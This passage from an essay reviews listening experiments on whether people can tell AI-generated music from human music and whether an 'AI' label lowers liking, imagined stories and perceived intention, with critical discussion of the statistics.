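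All of these tests that included human music predate Suno v6. Some researchers have compared v6 with other generators in blind tests. In *YuE2* (2026), expert listeners compared a new model with several Suno versions, up to v6 and v6-wild. Such comparisons show which generator experts prefer, but not whether they would mistake either generator's music for a person's. Given the trend since 2023, v6 would probably do better against human musicians than the Suno songs from Reddit did, though how much better is a guess.

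### What a wrong guess leaves open

Researchers often call these experiments musical Turing tests, after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal, but they are easier for the machine than the test he described. Turing's judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and can ask whatever seems likely to expose the machine, whereas a listener can't question a song. If listeners could ask the singer to explain the second verse, or to sing it again as if to a child, they could identify a fully generated track much sooner.

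The test also favours imitation. *Towards Evaluation of Autonomously Generated Musical Compositions* (2022) cites an argument by the researcher Christopher Ariza that the test seems valid only for systems that try to copy existing kinds of music. A program that wrote something new and wonderful might fail because listeners would notice that no person had written anything like it, while a program that produced average pop would pass. Passing therefore doesn't show that music is good, and plenty of human music that nobody wants to hear would pass too.

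What listeners know beforehand also matters. Stammer and colleagues note that researchers may tell listeners the music's source, tell them nothing or deliberately mislead them. People who know they are taking a test listen for faults, which they rarely do when they play music during chores. Laboratory figures would therefore overstate how well people detect generated music in everyday life, which fits with the generated tracks that Deezer's new subscribers had in their playlists.

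Even a perfect test of whether listeners can identify AI music, with current models and thousands of songs, wouldn't show that people value AI and human music equally. One reason is that people can prefer one song to another without knowing where either came from. A listener who scores exactly 50 per cent on "which is AI?" may still have strong and consistent opinions about which song is better. The preference studies measure those opinions, but only about the sound of a clip on one hearing.

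People also value things for reasons they can't hear. A father listening to unlabelled recordings of twenty children playing the same piano piece may be unable to pick out his daughter's, but he could still reasonably want hers rather than another child's. Deezer's participants seem to have felt something similar, since 52 per cent were uncomfortable about not being able to tell machine music from human music. Some may only have been embarrassed at failing the test, but if they cared only about the sound, they would have had little other reason to be uncomfortable.

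A defender of the view that only the sound matters can reply that the father has a daughter, whereas most listeners have no connection with the stranger who recorded a song on Jamendo. The reply is strong for that kind of music, because if people can't hear who made a song, don't know the artist and never look up the name, it's hard to say what they lose when a generator replaces the artist. The comparison with the father works better for musicians whom listeners already follow, but the blind tests deliberately left those musicians out. Figueiredo and colleagues had to exclude anyone who recognised even one of the songs, because recognising a song would have revealed the answer.

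Attachment to music also takes time to form, and a listening test that lasts ten seconds, or even four minutes, ends before it can begin. Béchard, who wrote the Scientific American article, grew up with mixtapes of songs that he or his friends loved. He can't imagine a friend handing him a drive full of AI tracks and telling him there are infinitely more. This is one man's intuition, and teenagers who swap Suno songs may find it old-fashioned. But a mixtape meant something because a friend had chosen each song after listening to it for a while.

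Blind tests weaken one form of the expression view, the claim that listeners can plainly hear when a person is missing from the music. Listeners did no better than chance on random pairs, and many preferred Suno's clips. They can't all have been careless, since the Brazilian researchers had screened for attention and their listeners spent about three minutes on each pair. The remaining form of the view is that people would feel differently about the same song if they knew where it came from.

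## Whether an "AI" label makes people like music less

Label experiments test this by changing what listeners believe about a piece without changing how it sounds. Researchers assign the labels at random, so with enough listeners the two groups should be about equally musical, cheerful and fond of the genre. If the group given the AI label still rates the piece lower, the difference must come from what they believe about it.

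Choosing the label at random matters because it prevents listeners' liking for a track from influencing whether they think a human made it. When Stammer and colleagues had people guess the origin of each track, the tracks that seemed more human also tended to be better liked, with a correlation of 0.78 (1 would be a perfect match). People may enjoy music more when they think a human made it, or they may assume that good music must be made by humans.

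Testing the effect of a label also requires playing the same recording under each label. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviewed 18 listener studies and separated label experiments from studies that compare AI tracks with different human tracks. In the second kind of study, AI tracks may do badly only because of poor mixing.

Some researchers give each listener only one label, which makes the purpose of the experiment hard to guess. But people vary a lot in how generously they rate music, so this method takes hundreds of participants. Other researchers give each listener both labels, on different pieces or on two versions of the same piece, and compare each person's ratings under the two labels. This takes far fewer participants, but they can more easily guess the purpose of the experiment.

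To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers divide the gap between the average ratings by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary:

*d* = (average with human label − average with AI label) ÷ standard deviation

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random listener who is told the music is by a human will rate it higher than a random listener who is told it is by AI about 56 per cent of the time when *d* is 0.2, and about 64 per cent of the time when *d* is 0.5.

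### Early results with quartets, electronic music and classical excerpts

In an early experiment, published by Pasquier and colleagues in 2016, musicians performed string-quartet pieces written by people and by computer programs. Listeners rated the recordings after receiving different information about the composer. According to Stammer and colleagues, the label made no significant difference. But because musicians played every piece, listeners who believed a computer had written it could still respond to the human performers, which a Suno track doesn't have.

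In 2023 Pasquier and two colleagues asked 163 people to rank ten excerpts, five by humans and five by computers, before and after telling them which were which. Metacreation Lab's *Human Bias Against AI Composed Music* reports that the later rankings showed no bias against the computer pieces, and that people who knew more about computers were no more lenient towards them. Some listeners may have been reluctant to change a judgement they had already made. But Tubadji and colleagues also collected ratings before and after revealing where the music came from, and in their experiment the AI pieces fared worse after the reveal, especially among music experts.

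In *AI composer bias* (2023), Shank and colleagues found that an AI label lowered people's liking for classical excerpts but not for electronic ones. They first played both kinds of music and asked people who had composed it. People attributed the electronic music to AI more often, and they liked music less if they thought an AI had composed it. As with the guesses in Stammer's experiment, this doesn't show whether the belief caused the dislike or the dislike caused the belief. So the researchers assigned labels to electronic music and found no effect on liking. They suspected that electronic music already sounds like something an AI would make, so they switched to "human-sounding" classical excerpts, and the AI label did lower liking.

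He and Sun list five samples for this research, ranging from 136 to 399 people. They note that human composers wrote all the music, so the experiments measure only the effect of what listeners believed about who made it. The label affected liking and perceived quality more consistently than how pleasant or stirring people found the music.

The idea that genre explains the difference is reasonable, but Shank and colleagues proposed it after finding no effect in their first label experiment, and nobody has directly measured the expectations it depends on.

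### A pianist who pretended to play

In *AI Performer Bias* (2025), Giombini, Ansani and colleagues studied performers instead of composers. Their 120 participants watched three classical piano performances, each in two versions with identical sound. A professional pianist pretended to play in one version, while in the other the keys moved by themselves, supposedly controlled by an AI.

People found the pianist's performances more likeable, more engaging, more positive in emotion and of higher quality. When the researchers asked what differences they had heard, participants described nonexistent ones in rhythm, tempo, dynamics and dissonance. Musical expertise did not prevent this. These listeners heard what they had been led to expect, as did the critics who heard old age and illness in Joyce Hatto's discs.

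The experiment changed the label and also removed the pianist from view. A pianist's movements are interesting to watch and can make a phrase look tender or violent, so some of the gap may come from not seeing a person play rather than from any belief about AI. The researchers could have tested this by showing another group the self-playing piano and saying that it was replaying a human performance. If that group's ratings were also low, beliefs about AI would not explain the gap.

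### 178 listeners and 76 generated tracks

Stammer and colleagues used music that really was AI-generated. They wrote 38 prompts covering 15 subgenres, from bossa nova to doom metal, and gave each prompt to two generators, Suno and Stable Audio, which produced 76 instrumental tracks. Each participant received one of three introductions and then heard 18 of the tracks, twice each. The researchers averaged the ratings in two ways.

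| What the researchers said | People | Liking (1–5), by track | Liking, by person | Emotion (0–100), by track | Emotion, by person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These are film soundtracks | 63 | 3.18 | 3.15 | 28.8 | 31.0 |
| AI composed these | 56 | 2.88 | 2.87 | 23.4 | 29.2 |
| Some are human and some AI: guess which | 59 | 2.87 | 2.89 | 21.9 | 29.4 |

The averages by track make the evidence look stronger than it is. If a few people who rate music harshly happened to be in the AI group, they would pull down the averages of dozens of tracks, and an analysis that treats each track as separate evidence would count those same people again and again. The researchers assigned labels to people, so the averages by person are safer to rely on. They show a gap in liking of 0.28 points between the soundtrack and AI groups, or a *d* of about 0.4. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about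 2.5 per cent of the time.

The emotion result does not hold up under the same check. The soundtrack label appears to make music much more moving when ratings are averaged by track, but the three groups hardly differ when ratings are averaged by person. The two sets of emotion averages also differ by more than the order of averaging should explain, which is another reason not to rely on the larger by-track difference.

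Stammer and colleagues then ran a model that adjusted for age, gender, personality, musical habits and attitudes to AI, and allowed for differences among people and among tracks. The gap in liking shrank to 0.21 points (95 per cent interval −0.02 to 0.43). Because the interval includes zero, they call the effect non-significant, and they conclude that attitudes to AI largely drove the original difference.

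I don't think the numbers support that conclusion. The interval gives the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well. It includes zero, but it also includes the unadjusted gap of 0.28, and even 0.43, which would be a substantial drop on a five-point scale. The best-fitting value is 0.21, about three-quarters of the original gap. If the label had no effect, a gap this large would still turn up about 7 per cent of the time. That is weaker evidence than the usual 5 per cent standard requires, but a result of 7.1 per cent is close to one of 4.9 per cent, which would meet the standard, and missing it doesn't show that the label has no effect.

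The experiment also assigned labels to participants at random. Attitudes to AI could therefore explain a gap between the groups only if one group happened to include more AI enthusiasts, or if the experiment changed what people said about AI.

The second possibility is a real concern because Stammer and colleagues measured attitudes last, after all the listening. Hearing 18 mediocre tracks labelled "AI" may well have lowered listeners' opinions of AI. If it did, an AI-group listener who finished with the same attitude as a soundtrack listener probably started out more favourable to AI. That listener may also have rated the music more generously, so adjusting for attitudes may have hidden part of the label's negative effect.

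We don't know how much this mattered. The attitude questions were about AI in general, and a few minutes of smooth jazz may not change anyone's mind about that. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), which is about AI-generated pictures, has the same weakness and recommends asking about attitudes before people see the work. Asking beforehand can give away the purpose of the experiment, but researchers could ask the questions in a separate survey a week earlier.

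The soundtrack label causes a different problem. Listeners given that label weren't told that a human composed the music, although most of them probably assumed it. People also tend to like film music, as the researchers acknowledge, and some listeners may have pictured a scene to go with it. Only the other two groups read definitions of AI and AI music tools before they began. So the AI label may have lowered ratings, or the soundtrack label may have raised them. The group that had to guess gave almost the same ratings as the AI group, which is consistent with both explanations. Suspecting that the music was AI-generated may have lowered ratings as much as being told so, or neither may have had any effect. A group told that a human musician had composed the tracks would have helped to settle the question.

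Which AI system made the music had a much clearer influence on liking than any label did. People rated Suno's tracks 0.59 points higher than Stable Audio's, with a narrow interval of 0.52 to 0.66. That difference is nearly three times the adjusted label gap.

### Pop songs by TuneSoft and Victoria Moore

Suqi Chia and colleagues in Singapore expected an AI label to make listeners like pop songs less, but found no such effect. Hedrih (2025) describes their study in *An “AI” label fails to trigger negative bias in new pop music study*. The researchers used Suno to make eight songs from the prompt "pop genre, happy and chill", then played a 30-second excerpt from each chorus to 64 university students. For each student, they credited four randomly chosen songs to humans with names like Victoria Moore and the other four to AI composers with names like TuneSoft.

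The students reported more happiness, interest, awe and energy when they thought an AI had composed the song. Their liking for the song, wish to hear it again and willingness to buy it didn't differ.

I wouldn't conclude from this that an AI label makes pop more enjoyable. The students answered questions about many kinds of response and only one changed, so the change could well be due to chance. The researchers started with 90 students and dropped those who guessed the purpose or weren't paying attention. This was sensible, but people with strong feelings about AI music may be the most likely to notice that an experiment is about it. Some of the remaining students may also have been impressed that a machine could do this at all, which would raise "awe" and "interest" without making them like the song more.

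The result is still some evidence against a general prejudice towards AI music. The songs were actually AI-generated, had vocals, and were in a genre the students knew well (83 per cent put pop among their three favourites), and every student encountered both labels. A large dislike of AI-made pop should have shown up under these conditions.

### Larger experiments published in 2026

Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2026), in *Moral echoes*, also used pop songs with vocals. They recruited 400 people in Britain and the United States, told them that the study was about music and memory, and had them read a short description of each song's supposed creator. Half read about human musicians and half about AI models. The lyrics were in Norwegian so that the words wouldn't interfere. Norwegian singers had recorded the songs, and the researchers had then used AI to replace the singers'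 voices with cloned ones, so both descriptions were partly true.

When the description was otherwise neutral, people liked the songs 4.1 points less out of 100 if they thought an AI model had made them. The 95 per cent interval runs from 10.1 points less to 1.9 points more. They also rated the supposedly AI-made songs lower for beauty, creativity and how moved they felt, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in liking works out to a *d* of roughly 0.14, which is below the usual threshold for a small effect.

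The same people reacted more strongly to bad behaviour. Descriptions of immoral conduct, such as a folk-pop artist bullying the young musicians who worked for him as stagehands, lowered liking by about 7 points compared with neutral descriptions. The drop was similar for humans and AI models. Fleckenstein and colleagues point out that listeners may have been judging the people who built the AI. One of their descriptions mentions a team of researchers at a university in Oslo, so the "AI" condition did not completely exclude people.

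The largest experiment, from Germany, is reported in *When Music is Made by AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026). The researchers first played AI-generated electronic dance music to 425 people and told only some of them where it came from. Knowing the origin made no difference to ratings, whether or not the music had vocals, according to the researchers' summary in ProMarket, *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026). They then played human and AI songs to 1,248 regular listeners of pop or electronic dance music. Listeners who didn't know the origin slightly preferred the AI songs. Those who knew were less keen to hear the AI songs again and would pay less for them, an effect that came mainly from the pop listeners.

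That experiment is more informative than most of the others because it was large, its labels were true, and its comparison resembles a choice that streaming services face. A service can label a track as AI-generated or leave it unlabeled, but it can't reasonably credit an AI-generated track to a human composer such as Victoria Moore.

In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2026), Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri asked 152 participants to choose between two clips instead of rating them. Participants heard a calm pair and an upbeat pair, each with one instrumental by Suno and one by a composer at Myndstream, a wellness music company that employs one of the researchers. Some participants saw the true labels, some saw them swapped, and some saw none.

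| Labels | Chose the Suno clip, calm pair | Chose the Suno clip, upbeat pair |
|---|---|---|
| True | 41% | 37% |
| Swapped, so Suno's clip appeared to be human | 72% | 50% |
| None | 69% | 39% |

The beliefs of people who saw no labels help explain the third row. For the calm pair, about three-quarters of them thought Suno's clip was the human one, and four-fifths thought the human clip was AI. Their guesses mostly matched the swapped labels, and they chose almost exactly as the group shown those labels did. They identified the upbeat clips more accurately, and for that pair they chose more like the group with true labels. The agreement between beliefs and choices is suggestive, but it rests on only two pairs of clips, and people may have thought the calm Suno clip was human because they liked it.

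The researchers also asked which clip was better at producing the intended mood. Most people in every group chose the human one, and the labels didn't significantly affect their answers. So someone could prefer a clip because of its label without finding it more soothing.

Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe found that people who had listened to a song for 60 seconds rated it just as highly with an AI label as with a human one. However, they were still 15 to 25 per cent less willing to endorse the AI version (University of Dayton, *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play*, 2026).

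### How large the effect is for pictures

Nobody has yet produced a pooled estimate for music comparable to those for visual art. He and Sun decided against calculating one because the experiments differed too much in their music and questions, and too few reported usable effect sizes. De Rooij's *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025) combines results from dozens of comparisons and sorts them by the kind of response.

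| Response to the artwork | Studies | Effect sizes | Average effect of believing AI was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, such as how the picture looks | 6 | 16 | Small and negative |
| Emotion and valuation, including liking | 27 | 94 | Small and negative |
| Knowledge and meaning | 26 | 49 | Moderate and negative |

If music resembles pictures, we should expect an AI label to lower liking a little, and an experiment with a few dozen people per group will often fail to detect it. The results for music also seem to follow the same order as those for pictures. He and Sun found that AI labels affect reflective judgements, such as quality and authenticity, more consistently than immediate feelings. In an experiment by Agudo and colleagues with 250 people, the AI label lowered judgements of a musical piece's quality and of its creator's sensitivity, but made no significant difference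 to the emotion people reported. Wu and Holmes found in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?* that the stories listeners imagine while a piece plays also suffer.

The bias against AI pictures varied with the audience's age, the style of art and the setting. Even after allowing for these, the results differed so much that *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* concludes the bias is unlikely to be a built-in feature of how people respond to art. Results for music could also easily differ from those for pictures, since a picture takes a second to look at and shows no one performing.

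### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Music | What each listener met | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI composer bias* | Electronic | AI or human label | None found |
| *AI composer bias* | Classical | AI or human label | Liked less |
| Giombini and colleagues | Classical piano on video | Both | Liked less |
| Stammer and colleagues | 15 subgenres | One | Probably liked less |
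| Chia and colleagues, in Hedrih | Suno pop | Both | Liking unchanged, emotions more positive |
| Fleckenstein and colleagues | Vocal pop | One | Perhaps liked slightly less |
| Friedrichsen and colleagues, 425 people | Electronic dance | AI label or none | None found |
| Friedrichsen and colleagues, 1,248 people | Pop and electronic dance | True label or none | Less wish to hear again, mainly for pop |
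| Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri | Calm and upbeat instrumentals | Both | Chosen less often |

Genre accounts for some of this. Two experiments in separate countries, each with hundreds of listeners, found no penalty for electronic music, while both classical experiments found one. Déguernel and colleagues also found signs of bias among people who play Irish folk music, who presumably care more than most about where a tune comes from. But the results for pop are inconsistent. Stammer and colleagues, who covered five main genres in one experiment, found no sign that the label mattered more in jazz or soul than in electronic music. They had only about fifteen tracks per genre, so they could have missed a modest difference. I'd guess that genre matters because people expect a human to be involved more strongly in some genres than in others.

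Differences in listeners' attitudes to AI could lead studies to find conflicting average effects, even if the label affected almost everyone. If an AI label makes half the listeners rate a song 0.3 points lower and the other half rate it 0.3 points higher, the average effect is zero. *Know Your Author* (2026) found something similar for short stories, with an average effect near zero. Readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story with an AI label, while readers who liked AI showed little or no penalty. A sample of Singaporean students and a sample of Irish fiddlers might therefore give opposite results and both be accurate.

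The evidence on whether attitudes to AI affect this bias in music is mixed, though. In the piano experiment, the size of the bias depended on listeners' attitudes. Dunham and colleagues, whose larger study had 372 participants, found that an AI label lowered appreciation most among people who think creativity is uniquely human. Stammer and colleagues found no such pattern. In their experiment, people who viewed AI favourably liked the music more in every group (a correlation of 0.37 overall), including the group who thought they were hearing soundtracks. A prejudice triggered by the label can't explain that. Perhaps these listeners are open to both new technology and new sounds, or could tell that the tracks were AI-generated, or are easier to please.

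Listeners may also object to AI on moral grounds. Some of Stammer's participants wrote that AI music "undermines and abuses artists" or complained about training without consent. If that is why they mark a song down, their lower ratings have little to do with the absence of a human artist and resemble the penalty for the bullying folk-pop singer. Researchers could check by labelling the same track "made by AI trained on licensed music" for some listeners and "made by AI trained without permission" for others. Stammer and colleagues suggest a similar experiment, which would test whether licensing deals like Suno's can reduce the bias.

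The effect seems stronger when the same people are given both labels. Fleckenstein and colleagues note that Shank's team found this, and both the piano experiment and the swapped-label experiment used that design. The contrast reminds people that the label is something they can have an opinion about. The students in Chia's study are the exception. They were given both labels and liked the songs equally.

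Asking people to choose between clips can also make a small effect look large. Averaged over the two pairs in Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri's experiment, the Suno clips got 39 per cent of choices with true labels and 61 per cent with swapped ones. If the differences in how much people liked the two clips follow a bell curve, that change takes a shift of about 0.56 standard deviations. Swapping changes both labels at once, so each label accounts for about 0.28. This estimate is rough, because some people chose neither clip and the units aren't quite the same as for ratings. But it is close to the *d* of 0.3 that Fleckenstein and colleagues derived from Shank's experiment with classical music when they planned their own, so the large change in choices and the modest difference in ratings may reflect much the same effect.

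Sample size explains much of the rest. Fleckenstein calculates that an experiment that gives each person one label needs about 176 people per label to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. Stammer and colleagues had 63 and 56 people in the two groups that matter most, which gives a bit more than a one-in-three chance. When the true effect is small, some experiments of this size will detect it and others won't, even if all are run correctly. Those that do will tend to overestimate it, because with so few people the measured gap has to be larger than the true one to count as significant.

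The experiments suggest that an AI label lowers liking for unfamiliar music by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations on average, with almost no effect for electronic music and perhaps a larger one for classical. This is my reading of a messy set of results, and attitudes may have changed since the data were collected. Fleckenstein's team collected their data in May 2025, and the German and swapped-label experiments date from 2024, before the Velvet Sundown affair and before most people had knowingly heard a generated song. Stammer and colleagues suspect that people who once found AI music fascinating increasingly see it as a threat.

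Like the blind tests, these experiments used music that meant nothing to the listener beforehand, mostly in short excerpts. Learning that an AI was involved lowers these listeners' enjoyment by a few points, but they would probably have soon forgotten the song anyway. A fan who had waited two years for a singer's album and then learned that Suno had generated the vocals would have much more to lose, and nobody has run that experiment.

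## What believing in a human author adds to listening

Suppose a woman hears a piano piece on the radio and pictures a child running away from home. Then the presenter says a computer program composed it. Going by the label experiments, she will probably like the piece only slightly less. But she may also stop picturing the child, and a rating of how much she liked the music wouldn't show that.

Psychologists call this kind of imagining narrative listening. Sarah Wu and Kevin Holmes, who studied it in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, thought it might depend on common ground between composer and listener. Americans, for example, imagine more engaging stories when listening to Western classical music than to Chinese music. People may feel they have even less in common with a computer.

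### Fewer stories for "AI" music

Wu and Holmes first played 99 American adults six one-minute clips of music by Beethoven, Mozart, Ravel, Debussy, Schoenberg and Albert Ketelbey, synthesised from digital scores. They told the listeners that each clip was by either a computer or a human. After each one, listeners reported whether they had imagined a story, how engaging it was, and how far the music seemed intended to express something. They then guessed who had composed the clip and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

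The researchers scored each guess from −100 (certain it was a computer) to 100 (certain it was a human). Among people who imagined stories for some pieces but not others, the pieces that prompted a story scored 25 on average, and the rest scored −17. Engagement rose by 0.007 points on a six-point scale for each step towards "human", or 1.4 points over the full 200 steps.

Humans had composed all the pieces, so this can't be an effect of who wrote the music. Some of it may come from how the pieces sound, since Schoenberg's suite struck listeners as the most computer-like and prompted the fewest stories. But for four of the six pieces, people who heard the same clip were more likely to imagine a story if they thought a human had composed it. The belief may have encouraged the story, or a vivid story may have convinced people that a human had written the music. Wu and Holmes acknowledge both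 possibilities and ran a second experiment to test whether the belief has an effect of its own.

This time 300 people heard eight piano clips while the screen showed either "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI". Four were by Beethoven, Ketelbey, Mozart and Ravel. AIVA, a composing program, wrote the other four using those clips as models. Half the labels were false. The table combines results from the article and its supplement, *AI-Composed Music & Imagined Narratives*.

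| What people reported | "Human" label | "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined a story | 57% | 50% |
| How engaging the story was (1–6) | 3.42 | 3.23 |
| How enjoyable, moving, intense and so on the music was (1–6) | 3.66 | 3.50 |
| How far the music was trying to express something (1–6) | 4.14 | 3.78 |

These differences are small. A listener would imagine about one fewer story for every fourteen pieces labeled as AI music. The gap in engagement is about 0.17 standard deviations, similar to the effect of labels on liking. Wu and Holmes describe listening to supposed AI music as "devoid of the mental narratives" that human music prompts, but that is much too strong, because people still imagined a story half the time.

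Whether a person or an AI had actually composed a clip made no significant difference to the number of stories or how engaging they were, though four pairs of clips are too few to show much about AI music in general. The AI label reduced the number of stories for seven of the eight clips; the exception was the one Ravel composed. The p-value for the label's effect on engagement (p < 0.0001) probably overstates the certainty, because it comes from a statistical model in which the label affects every clip equally.

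Before this experiment, Wu and Holmes had run two others with short cover stories instead of labels. The share of pieces that prompted a story fell by five percentage points in one and two in the other, and engagement fell by 0.19 and 0.13 points. Most of these results weren't statistically significant, and the researchers consider both experiments too weak to rely on. But every difference was in the same direction, which makes it more likely that the effect is real, though small.

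The listeners made up these stories themselves. About half of those in the first experiment imagined a story for a movement of a Mozart piano sonata, although Mozart didn't attach one. So a listener who stops imagining a story loses something she made up herself, not a message from Mozart. The thought of a human composer apparently encourages such imagining a little. When people wrote down their stories, those who believed in a human composer wrote about much the same things as those who didn't.

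### Whether the music seems to mean anything

The label had its largest effect on communicative intention, the impression that the music was meant to express something. Ratings of intention fell by 0.36 points, about twice as much as ratings of engagement. People who are told that an AI composed a piece may see less reason to look for a story in it if they conclude that nobody meant anything by it.

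Further analyses fit this explanation. Among listeners who gave similar ratings for intention and for general impressions such as enjoyment, the label made no further difference to stories or engagement. But general impressions predicted engagement even better than intention did, so the label may just have made people enjoy the music less, which then caused the other effects. The order of the questions is also a problem, because people rated intention after answering the questions about stories, and someone who has just pictured a chase may well decide that the music was meant to depict one.

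To isolate the effect of intention, researchers would have to vary it separately from the label. They could describe every piece as AI-generated but tell half the listeners that a woman had asked the program for music about her brother leaving home. Wu and Holmes came close to this by accident in their second cover-story experiment. The AI version of the Beethoven clip was supposedly a response to a user's request for "dramatic, intense music", so a person had wanted something expressed. That experiment had the smallest gap in stories, at two points. The difference between two points and seven could easily be chance, but we would expect it if listeners mainly want somebody to have meant something.

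The intention ratings are also hard to explain on the expression view. Even with an AI label, the music scored 3.78, slightly above the middle of the scale. Some people may not have believed the labels, or people may hear music as an attempt to express something whether or not they believe it has an author, much as they see a basset hound's face as sad without thinking the dog is unhappy.

### Listening to a composer in a brain scanner

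People who answer questionnaires may report what they think they ought to feel about computer-generated music. In *Understanding the intentions behind man-made products*, Steinbeis and Koelsch (2009) partly avoided this problem by scanning people's brains while playing them music supposedly either written by a composer or generated by a computer. The music was the same in both conditions, according to *Toward a Neural Chronometry for the Aesthetic Experience of Music*.

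When people believed a person had composed the music, the scans showed activity in a network that people typically use to work out what others think or want. It includes the anterior medial frontal cortex, which lies behind the middle of the forehead. Activity there was greatest in people who later said they had heard the most intention in the composed pieces. Steinbeis and Koelsch concluded that people automatically treat human products as signs of another mind.

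This is fairly direct support for the idea that listeners respond to a person through the music, as Tolstoy and Collingwood thought. It isn't evidence that they enjoy the music more as a result. Brain regions have more than one function, so activity in these areas can't prove that a listener was thinking about the composer, although the link with the later questionnaire makes it more plausible that they were.

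The mind may not have to be human. *Re-imaging the intentional stance* (Abu-Akel et al., 2020) reports that this network also responds to non-human targets, provided people believe that the target thinks. A listener who believed that a music model thinks might therefore respond to its songs somewhat as she does to a composer's. Similarly, in an experiment with 124 people, summarised by He and Sun, giving an AI composer humanlike attributes made people readier to accept it as a musician, and those who accepted it tended to appreciate its songs more.

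### Effort, originals and human uniqueness

Listeners might value a human author for reasons that have little to do with communication, such as the effort a person puts in. In 2004 Justin Kruger and colleagues told people that a poem had taken either four or eighteen hours to write. Those told eighteen hours rated it more highly and put a higher price on it, according to Big Think, and a similar experiment with a painting had the same result. Quality is hard to judge, so people seem to use effort as a clue. A song generated in seconds would do badly by this standard.

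Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, found that it is easy to change what people infer from effort. They exposed some participants to the idea that good art takes effort and others to the idea that it takes talent, and this affected whether participants took hard work as a sign of quality. That may be why hardly anyone thinks less of Schubert for writing "Erlkönig" in an afternoon. The finding also means that effort alone can't explain a dislike of generated music, since a listener who thinks in terms of talent may be impressed by how fast Suno works. Researchers could test the effort explanation by telling some listeners that the person behind an AI track had spent two months revising it. If that restored the ratings, it would support Dutton's view of art as achievement more than Tolstoy's view of it as shared feeling.

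Another explanation is that people want contact with an original maker. In 2012 George Newman and Paul Bloom asked people to imagine exact duplicates of objects such as paintings. Participants valued an original artwork more than its duplicate, partly because it was a unique creative act and partly because the artist had physically touched it. Physical touch helps explain why a fan would pay for a handwritten lyric sheet, but it is much less relevant to streaming, where every listener gets an identical copy that no musician has touched. The idea of a unique creative act applies better to streamed music. It also fits the case of the musicians who turned down pieces by David Cope's program because the program could always produce more.

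People may also be defending the idea that humans are special. According to Stammer and colleagues, Kobe Millet and colleagues found in *Defending humankind* (2023) that listeners felt less awe at music they thought an AI had composed and considered it less creative. Dunham and colleagues found the largest drop in appreciation among people who think only humans are creative. They also found that believing the music came from an AI went with less activity in the parasympathetic nervous system, which calms the body. Dunham's team interpreted this as a sign of threat, according to He and Sun.

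"Defending" may be the wrong word for some of these listeners. Someone who has long believed that creativity requires a human mind will naturally call an AI piece less creative, whether or not they feel threatened. The physical measurements are better evidence of a threat, but they come from one experimental setup. A stronger test would be to challenge people's belief in human uniqueness first, perhaps by having them read about AI's successes in other fields, and see whether they then rated AI music more harshly.

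Asking listeners why an AI label puts them off probably won't settle the question. In a 2026 essay for the *UCSD Guardian*, Rose Qianyi Sun, a doctoral student in computer music, described a test she had run with jazz and folk tunes. Her listeners confidently named complexity, repetition and melodic structure as their reasons for guessing "human" or "AI", but those features didn't consistently match the real source. People may be just as mistaken about why they enjoy a song less once they know AI made it.

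### When people assume a human made what they like

People may also reason in the opposite direction, from liking something to believing that a human made it. Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng examined this in *Beauty Is Human* (October 2026), using data from a blogger's public test of 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated. More than 11,000 people judged whether a human had made each picture, and most also named a favourite.

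People thought a human had made their own favourite picture 77 per cent of the time, while other people thought so of the same pictures only 55 per cent of the time. The researchers then allowed for some people saying "human" more readily than others and some pictures looking more human to everyone. People who had chosen a picture as a favourite were still 22 percentage points more likely to think a human had made it.

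The pattern appeared for all 50 pictures. It was about as strong for AI-generated favourites as for human-made ones, so people weren't just recognising famous paintings. Liking a picture was not a useful clue that a human had made it, since 56 per cent of the favourites were AI-generated, slightly more than the AI share of the other pictures.

Among the respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI-generated picture as their favourite, and four-fifths of those people believed a human had made it. Someone who makes this mistake can sincerely say that no AI picture has ever moved them, because they think the ones that did were made by humans.

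Listeners seem to respond more strongly to music they think a person made. In Stammer and colleagues' experiment, liking correlated with perceived humanness at 0.78. MIT Media Lab's *What listeners feel vs what they say* found that listeners were often more moved by a track when they believed a person had composed it, even if they were wrong. These results don't show whether the belief or the feeling came first.

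Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems before judging who had written each one. Each extra point on a seven-point quality scale was associated with an 11.5 percentage point higher chance of a "human" verdict. Liking a poem may have led people to believe a human wrote it, but the belief may also have come first, since a reader can suspect a chatbot from the opening line and rate the poem accordingly. Changing the order of the questions doesn't solve this problem. Other researchers had tried it with 65 people and 60 images, and the order made no difference.

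Some readers in the poetry experiment were told who wrote the poems. Those told it was a named poet rated the poems 0.81 points higher than those told it was an AI program. Readers who were told nothing rated the poems they took for human work 0.89 points higher than those they took for AI. This comparison is rough and may overstate how much of the 0.89-point gap comes from belief in a human author. The human label came with a known poet's name, so part of the 0.81 may be respect for famous poets.

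The same comparison gives a different result for music. In Wu and Holmes' first experiment, engagement differed by 1.4 points between certainty that a computer made the music and certainty that a human did, or 0.007 points for each of the 200 steps on the belief scale. In the second, the label changed engagement by 0.19 points. If belief explains the whole pattern, the label moved people's beliefs by only about 27 steps (0.19 ÷ 0.007). That is possible, because people may have doubted the label. Otherwise, much of the pattern in the first experiment had another cause, such as listeners crediting humans with music that had already caught their imagination. The estimate is rough because the two experiments used different people and partly different music.

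### Changing the pleasure instead of the label

Label experiments can only show that belief affects enjoyment. Testing the other direction means changing how much people enjoy the music, keeping the music the same, and telling them nothing about who made it. Chen and colleagues recommend an experiment of this kind. With a song, it could go like this:

1. Researchers give half the participants, chosen at random, a small surprise present to put them in a good mood. Then everyone hears the same unlabelled song.
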